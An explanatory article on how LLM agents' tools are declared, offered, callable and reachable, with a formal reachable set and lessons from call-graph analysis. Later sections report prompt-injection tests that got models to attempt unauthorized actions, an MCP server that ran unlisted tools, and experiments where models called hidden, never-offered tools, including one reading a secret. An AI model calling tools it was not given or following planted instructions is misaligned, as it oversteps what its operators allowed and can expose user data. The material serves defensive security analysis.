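# Which tools can an LLM agent actually call? Declared tools, reachable tools and how to tell them apart

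## How an agent's program turns model output into tool calls

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The model only produces text, so to read a file or send an email, it has to output text that names an operation, which the code then detects and performs. A *tool* is an operation that the agent's program can run when the model's output names it. Coding assistants and customer-service bots both work this way, though they differ greatly in which tools they have and where those tools come from.

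The *harness* is the program around the model that sends it input, receives its tool calls and executes them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives "scaffold" as another name for it, but usage is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) opens with one of its writers asking what people mean by the two words.

### One turn of the loop

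Suppose a company runs a support agent that can send email. A developer has written a function, `send_email`, that talks to the mail server. The developer has also written a description of it for the model:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send a plain-text email from the support address.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   {"type": "string"},
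      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

This is a *tool definition* in the format described in Anthropic's *Define tools*. It contains a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments. OpenAI's format has the same parts under slightly different field names. The definition doesn't include the function's code, and according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives that code, only the schema and, later, the result.

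A turn begins when the harness sends the model a request containing the conversation so far and a list of tool definitions. The model provider converts the definitions to text and places them in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, so they take up space and cost money like any other text. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests, as a rough guideline, providing fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn, and describes a search tool that lets the model load more definitions when it needs them.

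The model then either answers in prose or returns something like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": {"to": "alice@example.com",
            "body": "Your refund is on its way."}
}
```

At this point nobody has sent an email. The harness has a name and some arguments, and it must find the code that goes with the name. The part of the harness that does this is the *dispatcher*, and the code it finds is the *handler*. A dispatcher can be very small:

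```python
HANDLERS = {"send_email": send_email,
            "get_weather": get_weather}

def dispatch(name, arguments):
    if name not in HANDLERS:
        raise ValueError("no such tool: " + name)
    return HANDLERS[name](**arguments)
```

OpenAI publishes a similar one, with a branch for each known function and an error for any other name. This code, not the definition, determines what a tool name does, and nothing in the loop forces the two to agree. If a developer deletes the definition of `send_email` but leaves the entry in `HANDLERS`, the program no longer tells the model about the tool. The handler will still run if the model produces the name, for instance because it appears earlier in the conversation. Frameworks make the simplest mismatches less likely by generating both parts from one source. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, can turn any Python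 function into a tool and write the schema automatically.

Before the handler runs, the program may check whether the call needs approval. Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, lets a developer wrap tools in a function that makes this decision based on the state of the run, the tool's definition and the arguments. In an example in Pydantic's *Toolsets*, a test model calls two temperature tools, one for Celsius and one for Fahrenheit, and the run stops with both calls pending. The program then approves the Celsius call, which returns 21.0, and refuses the Fahrenheit call, which returns "The tool call was denied". Since the check can depend on the arguments, the same tool may run freely for an address inside the company but require approval for an address outside it. If a person takes an hour to decide, the run waits. OpenAI's *Running agents* advises developers to resume it from the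 saved state rather than treat the approval as a new message from the user.

Finally, the handler runs and the harness sends the result back to the model, labelled with the call's `id` so that the model can match it to the call. The harness returns failures the same way. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness marks a failed result as an error and includes the error message, and if an argument was missing, Claude (Anthropic's model) will typically correct the call and retry two or three times. The harness sends the whole conversation so far, including the new result, for the model's next turn. The loop continues until the model returns a response without tool calls or something else stops it, such as a length limit.

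Some tools work differently. For web search, code execution and some others, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, possibly several times within one request. The developer's program only enables the tool and reads the results, so it contains no handler for it. For the shell and text-editing tools, Anthropic publishes the schema and the developer supplies the handler. For controlling a desktop or browser, Anthropic uses a single unnamed entry that stands for a fixed set of tools, such as taking a screenshot, so counting the entries in a request undercounts the tools. In some products, the loop also runs outside the developer's program. For example, OpenAI's hosted Agents API runs the harness of Codex, its coding agent, on the developer's behalf.

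### Four routes from a tool to an agent

The loop starts from a list of tool definitions and a set of handlers. Tools commonly get into an agent's program in four ways, which differ in how much a reader can learn from the code that sets up the agent.

In direct attachment, the simplest method, the developer names the tool in the code that constructs the agent. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for analysing agents' source code, gives a short example in the style of OpenAI's SDK. A line above the function `web_search` marks it as a tool, and a few lines further down the constructor of a research agent contains `tools=[web_search]`, so a reader can see the connection without running the code.

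A *toolset* is a group of tools that a developer attaches together. In Pydantic's framework, several agents can share one toolset, and the program can swap it for another at run time or filter it before each step. The developer may supply toolsets when constructing the agent or starting a run, or supply a function that builds one based on the circumstances of the run. A handler can also register new tools for later steps. The line that constructs the agent may therefore contain only the name of a toolset or of a function that returns one.

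In a *workflow*, code fixes the order of the steps. Some steps run a model and others run tools directly. LangGraph, a widely used framework of this type, represents the steps as nodes in a graph and the permitted transitions as edges. A tool that runs as a fixed step needs no definition, because the code calls it directly. The program uses the tool, but whether it counts as one *the agent can call* depends on what that phrase means. Developers can also move a call from the model to code within a single tool. OpenAI advises that if a call to `mark_location()` always follows a call to `query_location()`, the developer should move the marking into the query function. The developer then gives the model one tool instead of two, and the program still does the same work.

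The last route is an *MCP server*, a separate program that lists and runs tools for agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how the application requests a list of tools from each connected server and merges the lists into one registry for the model. When the model picks a server's tool, the application forwards the name and arguments to that server, which finds the handler. Dispatch therefore happens twice, first in the application and then on the server, which may run on someone else's machine. The agent's own code may not show which tools a server offers. In an example from OpenAI, the entry for a remote server contains only a label, a description, an address and an approval setting. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and the session that many older explanations of MCP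 describe, and each request now carries everything the server needs to process it.

### Handoffs and sub-agents

An agent may also gain tools through another agent. A *handoff* transfers control from one agent to a second, which continues the run with its own instructions and tools. OpenAI describes handoffs as "specialized tool calls", and its SDK adds one branch to the loop to handle them. If the model has handed off, the harness switches agents and continues the loop.

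In an example from Wang and colleagues, a research agent has `web_search` and a handoff to an operations agent. The operations agent has `send_email`, which comes from an MCP server and always requires approval. The user asks for a search for recent updates and a message to a colleague about them. The research agent's own tools don't let it send email, but a run that starts with that agent can end with an email if someone approves it.

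A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to delegate part of a task. Usually the parent gets the result back and stays in charge, whereas after a handoff the second agent takes over. A sub-agent can have tools that its parent lacks. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) includes aA
 table of rules that a developer might want to specify and check, one of which is that a sub-agent should hold no capability that its parent lacks. The loop described above does not enforce this rule.

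### Why no single file need contain the list

Ordinary code computes the list of tools that the harness sends. A larger version of the support agent might get its tools from four places. Its constructor attaches `send_email` and a billing toolset from another team's package, with a filter that hides refunds unless the user is a member of staff. A configuration file contains the address of an MCP server for the customer database, and a field in the request turns on web search. Each place shows only part of the list. Even someone who reads all four won't learn the names of the server's tools or whether refunds are available, since that depends on who is logged in. A documentation page may have a complete list, but it may be out of date.

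Barke and Murali write that an agent's program is "no longer contained in a single body of source code". It is spread over prompts, tools, memories, policies and the logic that coordinates them, and the agent may rewrite some of these as it runs. Wang and colleagues describe a difficulty that arises even when all the source code is available. Conventional program analysis follows function calls, but in their example no call connects the research agent to `web_search`, or one agent to the other. The code passes a list to a constructor, and the framework makes the connection later, when a model's output contains the right name. An analysis that does not account for how the framework interprets `tools=[...]` can describe the inside of each handler accurately and still miss that an agent can run it.

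"The agent has this tool" may mean anything from the tool being named in a configuration file to a call to it appearing in a log, and people who ask whether an agent has a tool often need different answers.

Evaluators need to describe what they tested, including which tools the agent had. Anthropic notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, and that the software that runs the tests also provides tools. The agent under test can therefore have different tools from the product of the same name. If it fails a task that requires a shell, readers will want to know whether it had one.

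Security reviewers need to know what an attacker could cause by getting hostile text in front of the model. Wang and colleagues ran their analysis on 5,399 agent programs and reported 238 risks in which untrusted input could pass through a prompt to a tool with high privileges. They also use the analysis to produce bills of materials, which are inventories of a program's components. For an agent program, the inventory should record which agents can invoke which tools, information that a plain list of packages would omit.

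Developers who grant permissions have the most immediate need to know which tools an agent can call, because they must decide which calls need approval and which credentials the agent gets. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications show users which tools they expose to the model, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. A developer cannot write a specific rule for an unknown tool, but a blanket rule will cover it. Pydantic's approval wrapper, for example, requires approval for every call to the tools inside it unless the developer supplies a function that decides which calls need it. With MCP, credentials can also change which tools are listed, because a server may return only those that the caller's authorization permits. A developer who issues the agent a broader token may therefore give it new tools without changing its code.

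## What it means for an agent to have a tool

"The agent has this tool" has at least seven meanings that matter in practice. A small support program is enough to tell them apart.

### A support program with ten tools

The program contains six local tools: `search_orders`, `read_ticket`, `send_email`, `issue_refund`, `run_sql` and `export_report`. Simplified, and in no particular framework, the code that connects tools to its two agents looks like this:

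```python
refund_tools = Toolset([send_email, issue_refund])

refunds = Agent(toolsets=[refund_tools])
triage = Agent(tools=[search_orders, read_ticket],
               mcp_servers=[crm],
               handoffs=[refunds])
```

Every run starts with Triage, which can look up orders, read tickets and use `crm`, an MCP server for the customer database. Triage can hand off to Refunds. Regardless of who logs in, the harness sends Refunds the definitions of both its tools, but it runs `issue_refund` only for supervisors. On the last day of each month, a workflow step at the end of the run calls `export_report`. A developer wrote `run_sql` for debugging and never removed it, but no code connects it to an agent or a workflow.

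The `crm` server has four more tools. It lists `find_contact` and `update_contact`. It does not list `delete_contact` but runs it if a request names it. The server's operators add the fourth, `merge_contacts`, later.

When Triage's model requests a tool, the harness first looks for the name among Triage's local tools. If it finds nothing, the MCP client (the part of the program that talks to the server) forwards the name to the `crm` server without checking it against the list. A request for `run_sql` would therefore reach `crm`, which has no such tool and would return an error.

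### Seven meanings

A tool is *declared* if source code, configuration, a manifest or a registry names it. This is the easiest definition to check, because a text search finds declared tools, but it is also the least informative. `run_sql` meets only this definition.

A tool is *attached* if code or configuration connects it to a particular agent. Connecting the `crm` server to Triage attaches every tool the server runs, so `delete_contact` is attached to Triage even though it appears nowhere in the support program's own files.

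An *offered* tool is one whose definition the harness includes in the request to the model at a given step. Triage's model never receives a definition of `delete_contact`, because the harness builds its requests from the server's list, which omits it. Developers sometimes want a tool to be callable but not offered. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* describes a setting that hides a tool from the model but lets an interactive app call it, for example to change the quantity of an item in a shopping cart.

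A tool is *callable* at a given step if its handler would start when the model requested it by name with suitable arguments. A tool can be callable without being offered, like `delete_contact`. The model behind Refunds is offered `issue_refund`, but the tool is not callable when an ordinary member of staff is using the program, because the harness will refuse the call. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, instead calls a tool callable when an agent can identify it and construct a valid call to it. `delete_contact` would hardly qualify under that definition, since the model has no schema for it.

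A tool is *reachable* if it is callable at some step of some run that the stated assumptions allow. `send_email` is not callable when a run begins, because the active agent, Triage, does not have it. It becomes callable after one handoff, so it is reachable from the start.

A *triggered* tool runs as a fixed step in a workflow, without the model choosing it. `export_report` is triggered but not reachable, because no model output can run it. It still belongs in an inventory of what the program does. If a developer also attached it to Triage, it would be both triggered and reachable.

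An *exercised* tool is one that the program called in a recorded run. If the workflow runs `export_report` on the last day of each month, a recording from the tenth won't contain it. A recording from the last day will, and a reader could easily conclude that the agent can call the tool, even though the workflow made the call. A log therefore can't show which tools are reachable unless it also records whether the model or the workflow started each call.

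The table shows the ten tools at the first step of a run, when Triage is in charge, the user is not a supervisor and the server's operators have not yet added `merge_contacts`.

| Tool | Attached to | Offered now | Callable now | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | Triage | yes | yes | yes |
| `read_ticket` | Triage | yes | yes | yes |
| `find_contact` | Triage, through `crm` | yes | yes | yes |
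| `update_contact` | Triage, through `crm` | yes | yes | yes |
| `delete_contact` | Triage, through `crm` | no | yes | yes |
| `merge_contacts` | Triage, through `crm`, once added | no | no | yes, if the server may change |
| `send_email` | Refunds | no | no | yes |
| `issue_refund` | Refunds | no | no | only if supervisors are in scope |
| `export_report` | no agent | no | no | no (triggered) |
| `run_sql` | no agent | no | no | no |

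### The reachable set

The last column depends on assumptions, and a formula makes clear where they enter. Let an *environment* $e$ fix everything outside the model that affects a run: who logs in and what they type, which credentials the program holds, what each server returns and when, and whether a person approves a call. Let $E$ be the set of environments that the stated assumptions permit. Once $e$ and the model's first $k$ outputs $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are fixed, so is the state of the program. Write $C(e; o_1, \dots, o_k)$ for the set of tools callable in that state. The reachable set is

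$$R(E) = \{\, t : t \in C(e; o_1, \dots, o_k) \text{ for some } e \in E,\ k \ge 0 \text{ and } o_1, \dots, o_k \,\}.$$

In words, tool $t$ is in $R$ if some permitted environment and some sequence of model outputs make $t$ callable.

For the support program, $k = 0$ gives five tools: `search_orders`, `read_ticket`, `find_contact`, `update_contact` and `delete_contact`. One output, the handoff to Refunds, adds `send_email`. The count rises to seven in an environment where the server's operators have added `merge_contacts`, and to eight if a supervisor also logs in, which adds `issue_refund`. So $R$ has eight tools if supervisors are in scope and seven if they are not. Each total is one lower if we also assume that the server will stay as it is today. The handoff doesn't count as a tool here because it only changes which agent is in charge.

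Adding environments to $E$ can add tools to $R$ but never remove any. A reviewer who doesn't know whether supervisors will use the program, and who would rather list a tool too many than miss one, should therefore include environments with supervisors in $E$. The tools in $R$ are not necessarily all callable at the same step. For example, `search_orders` and `send_email` are never callable at the same step, though one run can use first one and then the other.

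The closest published precedent, *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), defines the same kind of set for outcomes instead of tools. It lists 599 outcomes that a coding agent might produce, such as deleting a file outside its workspace, and examines which of them three agents could produce in each of their configurations. An outcome belongs to the set if at least one admissible state of the running system allows it.

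In their results, OpenAI's Codex can realize all 599 outcomes in its Full Access mode and 597 in the mode that asks the user for approval, but 279 of those 597 require the user as well as the assistant. Asking for approval thus changed who had to take part in an outcome far more than it changed which outcomes were possible. Similarly, a tool that needs a person's consent stays in $R$ unless the assumptions exclude every environment in which the person consents.

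### Why the model may output anything

The formula places no restriction on $o_1, \dots, o_k$, so it allows sequences that no real model is likely to produce. The main justification is that part of what the model reads may come from someone hostile. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, places the model outside the boundary of trusted components and calls it "an untrusted parser and planner over text". Instructions hidden in an email can lead the model to request a harmful call, and so can a backdoor planted in its weights or an honest mistake. In each case the dispatcher receives only a name and some arguments. An analysis that allows any output doesn't have to establish which of these causes is possible.

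Even without an attacker, the code does not narrow the set of outputs to consider. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes agents in which the model works out the execution logic during the run, from the user's prompt and what it observes, so nobody knows the full set of execution flows beforehand.

Narrowing the set by testing the model would give fragile results. Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models in a sandbox, using text planted in the model's input to request an unauthorized action and present it as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average and fifteen flagship models in 19%, with individual models ranging from never to always. Wording mattered as much as the choice of model. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the planted text asked for it crudely and in every trial when the text tied it to the task. A developer who swaps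 models or an attacker who finds a better phrase could therefore overturn any conclusion drawn from such rates, but neither change affects $R$ if the rest of the program stays the same.

The drawback is that $R$ can contain tools the agent will never call in practice. It is an upper limit on what the agent will call, so anyone who reads it as a forecast will overestimate the danger.

If other code restricts what the model can output, an analyst should list that restriction as an assumption. In *constrained decoding*, the provider's software lets the model generate only text that fits a fixed grammar, which can include the list of permitted tool names. The model then cannot output any other tool name, so the analyst may leave those names out after stating the restriction.

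### Can call, is likely to call, needs

If a customer asks the support program when an order will arrive, the agent *needs* `search_orders`. It is *likely to call* `search_orders` and perhaps `read_ticket`. It *can call* seven or eight tools, including one that deletes contacts. These are three different sets of tools, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the tools that models call with the tools a request needs. The needed tools are the smallest set of available tools that can satisfy the request, taken literally. For example, a banking agent asked to "check my balance" needs only one call, to retrieve the checking account balance. The study tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. Every model called more tools than necessary, with an average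 of about 0.7 extra calls per request. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also left out more of the needed tools than any other model, so its low ratio isn't evidence of restraint.

The wording of the request made the biggest difference. Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague versions of the same requests led models to call 2.7 times as many tools as needed. Zhang and colleagues interpret this with a simple decision model. Let $\theta$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a tool is needed, $c^-$ the cost of leaving out a needed tool and $c^+$ the cost of an unnecessary call. Calling the tool is the cheaper choice whenever

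$$\theta > \frac{c^+}{c^- + c^+}.$$

If leaving out a needed tool seems nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request pushes more tools over that threshold. The paper uses this model to organize its findings and doesn't claim that it describes what happens inside an LLM. The model suggests why a larger set of tools tends to produce more unneeded calls. The paper also reports this pattern, though the number of these calls grew more slowly than the number of tools.

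"Needs" also has more than one definition. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt tasks from existing benchmarks and treated a tool as critical if every successful run had used it. If either of two tools would do the job and some successful runs used one while others used the other, this method marks neither as critical, whereas Zhang and colleagues' definition picks one. To check the method, Cheng, Cai and colleagues removed the critical tools and had people inspect 283 of the resulting tasks. Just over 94% had become impossible. The rest could presumably still be done in a way that none of the three models had used.

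They then gave nine models the tasks with the critical tools missing and told the models to stop if a task was not feasible. GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.5% of cases, the lowest average of the nine, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. It is therefore risky to infer an agent's tools from what it does, since an agent that starts working on a refund may have no way to issue one.

### Callable tools that are not offered

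A real server had the same flaw as the example with the omitted but working `delete_contact`. mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's software. It had three settings for restricting the available operations, such as allowing only those that read data, and its documentation described them as access controls. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, every version before 3.6.0 applied these settings when a client asked for the list of tools but not when a client called one, so any client that knew a tool's name could run it. The entry rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

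Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes*, which reproduces the project's advisory, traces the flaw to two functions. The function that answered list requests filtered the tools, but the one that answered calls ran the handler matching the requested name without applying the filter. Testers confirmed under all three settings that a deletion tool missing from the list still worked.

The flaw mattered most where several people or agents shared one server, because operators had relied on the settings to restrict some of them more than others. Operators could also require a token, but it only controlled who could connect, and anyone who connected could run every tool. The harm a caller could do depended on the server's own permissions, which in development clusters often cover the whole cluster. Version 3.6.0 applies the same filter to tool calls as to the tool list.

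Before the fix, the tool list that server returned was accurate about what it offered but left out much of what it would run. Such a difference usually comes from code a developer has added. In the official Python library for building MCP servers, for example, the list contains every tool the developer has registered, as Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting* explains.

A hidden tool is a practical problem only if it can be requested. An attacker with direct access to the server can do this without a model. A model can also request a tool that it was never offered, as Piotr Czapla of the research company Answer.AI discovered by accident. While he was working in Solveit, the company's programming environment, Claude 4.5 requested a note-adding function that it had not been given. The function existed, and the harness ran it, adding a new note.

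Czapla (2026), in *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem*, reproduced the behavior deliberately. The harness offered the model one tool, which read web pages. A second function, which read a secret, existed where the harness looked up handlers, but no request included its definition. Czapla switched off the library's protection and held a short conversation implying that the second function was available.

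Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both requested the hidden function, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about half its attempts. Two Gemini 3 models and Grok 4.1 Fast requested an unoffered tool after Czapla gave them an invented history in which the tool had already worked. GPT-5.2, which ran with constrained decoding, could not produce the hidden name and instead called the permitted web tool with an empty or irrelevant address. In a more realistic test, the harness connected Opus 4.6 to GitHub's MCP server and offered only a tool for listing issues. The model called a different tool on the server, received details of the user's account, and reported the user's email address.

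These were mostly single runs, so they give no useful estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Czapla writes that models refuse such requests nearly every time. Still, one success is enough to show that a tool is reachable. In one case, adding an exclamation mark to a message that had worked without it led to a refusal, which is a good reason not to count a model's refusals as a security control.

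A program can block calls to tools it hasn't offered by comparing the requested name with the list of offered tools before running anything. Answer.AI added this check to three of its libraries, with a few lines of code in each. Constrained decoding has the same effect but was less practical at the time. Czapla found that Anthropic's version took about a minute to prepare a set of fifteen tools and doubled the response time, and that the service rejected sets of more than twenty.

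A program needs a separate name check if its MCP client forwards any name, but not if its tool definitions and handlers come from one source. Mellafe Zuvic's audit describes both LangGraph and LlamaIndex, another agent framework, as looking up the requested name in a table of tools, so a name missing from the table runs nothing. By default, neither then checks whether the arguments are authorized. A tool can therefore be properly callable even though a particular call to it, such as a refund to an attacker's account, should never go through. $R$ records only tool names, so it doesn't show which calls should be allowed.

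In the support program, checking names in the client would remove `delete_contact` from $R$, but it would not affect other programs that connect to `crm`. If the server's operators omitted the tool because nobody should use it, they have to refuse the call on the server, as the maintainers of the Kubernetes server now do.

### Offered tools that fail for want of a credential

Developers are more familiar with the opposite mismatch, in which the model receives a tool's definition, requests the tool and gets a permission error. Whether this happens can depend on the program's type of token. GitHub (2026) describes three cases for its MCP server. With an older "classic" token, the server looks up the token's permissions when it starts and hides tools that need permissions the token lacks. With a newer fine-grained token, the server shows all its tools, and GitHub's API rejects calls the token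 doesn't cover. With a login through OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access, the remote server requests additional permissions when they are needed. Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a copy of the server's documentation, adds that the user then gets a prompt to authorize the missing permission.

In the OAuth case, the tool is offered but not callable until the user agrees. After that, it is both offered and callable. If $E$ includes users who agree, the tool was reachable even before the user agreed.

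The case of the fine-grained token is harder to classify because the tool's handler starts and sends a request, which the API then rejects. By the definition used here, the tool is callable, though the call achieves nothing. Other servers reject the call before the handler starts. Progress, a software company, documents a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that leaves a tool out of the list if the client lacks permission for it, and answers any attempt to call it with an "insufficient scope" error. That tool is not callable. A client can still offer it for a while, because MCP allows clients to keep a copy of the list, for five minutes in the specification's example, and someone may withdraw a permission during that time.

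Error messages help distinguish a missing tool from one that fails when called, if the log keeps them. In the Python library, calling a name the server never registered returns "Unknown tool", while a handler that starts and then fails returns "Error executing tool" followed by the reason. Both arrive as ordinary results with the same error flag set, according to Model Context Protocol, so a missing tool and a tool with a bad token look the same in a log that keeps only the flag.

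Suppose the support program's credential for `crm` allows it to read contacts but not change them. If the server starts the handler for `update_contact` and the database then rejects the change, the tool is still in $R$. If the server checks the credential first and refuses the call, `update_contact` is not in $R$ when the assumptions fix that credential, but it is when they allow a broader one.

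## Over-attribution, under-attribution and the lesson of call graphs

A list of an agent's tools can be wrong in two ways. Let $S$ be the set of tools on the list and $R$ the reachable set. *Over-attribution* means reporting a tool that the agent cannot reach, so the over-attributed tools are $S \setminus R$ (those in $S$ but not in $R$). *Under-attribution* means failing to report a tool that it can reach, so the under-attributed tools are $R \setminus S$. Two ratios measure how far a list suffers from each:

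$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Over-attribution lowers precision, the share of reported tools that are reachable, while under-attribution lowers recall, the share of reachable tools that appear in the list.

### Four estimates for the support program

Suppose supervisors use the support program and the operators of the `crm` server may change it, so $R$ has eight tools. The table scores four ways of estimating $R$.

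| Estimate | Tools reported | Of these, reachable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All local tool functions | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Static graph, server left unresolved | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same graph plus the server's start-up list | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| One recorded session | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The first estimate comes from searching the code for tool functions. It includes `run_sql` and `export_report`, which no model output can trigger, and misses every tool on the server. The second follows the attachments and the handoff, starting from Triage. This removes the two false entries but doesn't name the server's tools. The third adds the tools that `crm` lists when the program starts, `find_contact` and `update_contact`. It still lacks `delete_contact`, which the server never lists, and `merge_contacts`, which doesn't exist yet. The fourth comes from the log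 of a session in which the agent called `search_orders` and `find_contact`.

Three of the four estimates have perfect precision, including the worst one, so an analyzer for which only precision is reported may miss most of the tools it should find. The first and third estimates both contain six tools, so the length of a list is a poor guide to its quality. Recall is also limited because it counts every tool equally. The third estimate has a recall of 0.75, even though one of the two tools it omits deletes customer records.

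The scores also depend on the assumptions behind $R$. If supervisors never use the program, `issue_refund` is no longer reachable. The second estimate's precision then falls from 1.00 to 0.75 and its recall from 0.50 to 0.43, even though the list is unchanged.

An analyst can improve the second estimate without learning more names by adding an *unknown node*, an explicit entry for tools the analysis could not resolve. Here it would read "unknown tools on `crm`". This entry would not improve either ratio, since both count only names, but it would show readers where to look for the missing tools.

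### What each error costs

Over-attribution mostly wastes reviewers' time. Someone has to find out what `run_sql` does, and perhaps write an approval rule for it, before discovering that no agent has it. If many entries are for tools no agent has, reviewers will start to skim the list. Evaluators may also blame the model for failing a task when the agent lacked the tool for it.

Under-attribution can hurt people who never see the list. A developer who finds no deletion tool on it may give the program a `crm` token that permits deletion and write no approval rule. If hidden instructions in a ticket then lead the model to request `delete_contact`, the company's customers lose their records. A missing tool is also harder to notice than a false entry, because a reviewer can check an entry by looking for the code that attaches it but has no entry to check when a tool is missing.

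Which error matters more depends on the claim. One correct entry is enough to show that the agent can send email, but showing that it cannot delete contacts requires a list with no deletion tool missing. An analysis that supports claims about what the agent cannot do in general is *sound*, which here means that $S$ contains every tool in $R$ under the stated assumptions, so recall is 1.

### Call graphs and why they err on purpose

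Software researchers have studied the same two errors for decades in *call graphs*, which show which functions of a program may call which others. Each function is a node, and an edge from one function to another means that some possible run contains that call. Take this function:

```python
def close_ticket(ticket, notify):
    if ticket.is_open:
        save(ticket)
    notify(ticket)
```

The graph needs an edge from `close_ticket` to `save`, even if most runs skip that line. The last line is harder to analyze because `notify` is a parameter. If one caller passes in `send_email` and another passes in `write_log`, the graph needs edges to both, and the analysis has to trace values through the program to find them.

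No method can get every edge right for every program. Suppose a function runs `compute()` and then calls `delete_contact()`. The second call happens only if `compute()` finishes. A method that drew this edge correctly for every possible `compute()` could tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem for call graphs and notes that a program can have infinitely many runs of unlimited length. It is still possible to find the exact answer for one simple program, as the previous section did for the support program.

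The designer of an analysis can either include or leave out the edges that remain in doubt. Including them is called *over-approximating*. If the resulting graph has no path from one function to another, then no run leads from the first to the second, so over-approximation is the sound choice for showing that something cannot happen. If the designer left the doubtful edges out, a missing path would not rule out such a run.

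Recorded runs, by contrast, lead to under-attribution. They include only calls that happened, so they can miss calls the agent could still make. The usual terminology obscures this difference because "sound" has two meanings. Smaragdakis (2016) observes that people typically call a dynamic analysis, which is based on running the program, sound if it warns only of true bugs, but call a static analysis sound if it catches all bugs.

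Soundness alone is easy to achieve. *NoCFG* (2021), which presents a call-graph method for several languages, notes that a graph connecting every function to every other is sound. Assuming that an agent can call anything is similarly safe, but it is useless for writing permissions.

### Dynamic dispatch and reflection

Two common language features make over-approximation difficult. With *dynamic dispatch*, the object in a call determines which function runs. The line `channel.send(message)` may send an email or a text message, depending on what `channel` is. The simplest sound treatment, *class-hierarchy analysis*, adds an edge to the `send` function of every class that `channel` could belong to. This produces many false edges but misses nothing, as long as the analysis includes all the classes. In a set of slides, Smaragdakis considers a program that contains only one function with the right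 name. The analysis still can't prove that this function is the one that runs, because the program may load another with the same name while running.

*Reflection* lets a program look up code by a name held in a string. A sound analysis would have to include everything the string might name, which Smaragdakis considers too imprecise to be useful. Most tools therefore follow only strings whose values they can work out.

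Static call-graph tools can fail on strings that look easy to a person. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a short Java program that stores the word "Target" in a variable and, on the next line, loads the class with that name. OPAL, a widely used analysis framework, misses the call that follows, even with its full reflection support turned on. Its code recognizes a class name written directly inside the loading call, but not one passed in a variable. It prints no warning, so a security analyst could wrongly conclude that the missing function never runs.

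One such failure can leave a whole program out of the call graph. Helm and colleagues analyzed Xerces, an XML library whose main class Java finds through reflection, using a name stored in a system setting. Four of the eight analyses they tested returned an empty graph for the library's core, while the other four found at least 99% of the functions that ran.

### How much real call graphs miss

Nobody can compute the exact call graph in general, so every study measures recall against a substitute, and the choice of substitute affects the results.

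Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021) built PyCG, a call-graph tool for Python, and first tested it on 112 tiny programs they had written, each of which exercised one language feature. PyCG found every call in 103 of them. They then chose five popular packages of fewer than 3,500 lines each, and the first author worked out their call graphs by hand, which took about ten hours per package. On these, PyCG's precision was 99.2% and its recall was 69.9%, ranging from 61.6% to 89.7%. Two older tools had average recall of 20.6% and 14.4%. The team compared the handmade graphs with the output of the three tools and found that the first author had overlooked 90 of 2,506 edges. Any edge that the first author and all three tools missed would not count against PyCG, so its true recall may be somewhat lower.

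The gap between 92% of the tiny programs and 70% of real calls shows that testing an agent analysis on small examples can overstate how well it works. Real programs repeatedly use features that PyCG doesn't support. It ignores `eval`, which runs a string as code, and the effects of `getattr`, Python's usual means of reflection.

In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) used recorded runs of Java programs instead of handmade graphs. They ran 31 real programs with the programs' own tests and with generated ones, then compared the recorded calls with the output of static analyses. Median recall was 0.884. Turning on support for dynamic features raised it to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. Objects created or retrieved by code outside Java, and functions that the Java runtime calls without a matching line in the program, caused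 more of the misses than reflective calls did. Agent frameworks call tool handlers in much the same way as the Java runtime calls those functions.

Results elsewhere are often worse. Android apps rely heavily on a framework that calls their code, and *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) reports that even tools using class-hierarchy analysis found only 21% to 67% of the functions that ran. In *DyPyBench* (2024), static call graphs of 39 Python projects lacked 51% of the calls made in the projects' test runs. *NoCFG* includes a proof that its method is sound, but measured recall on five Python projects was 89% because the method doesn't support reflection.

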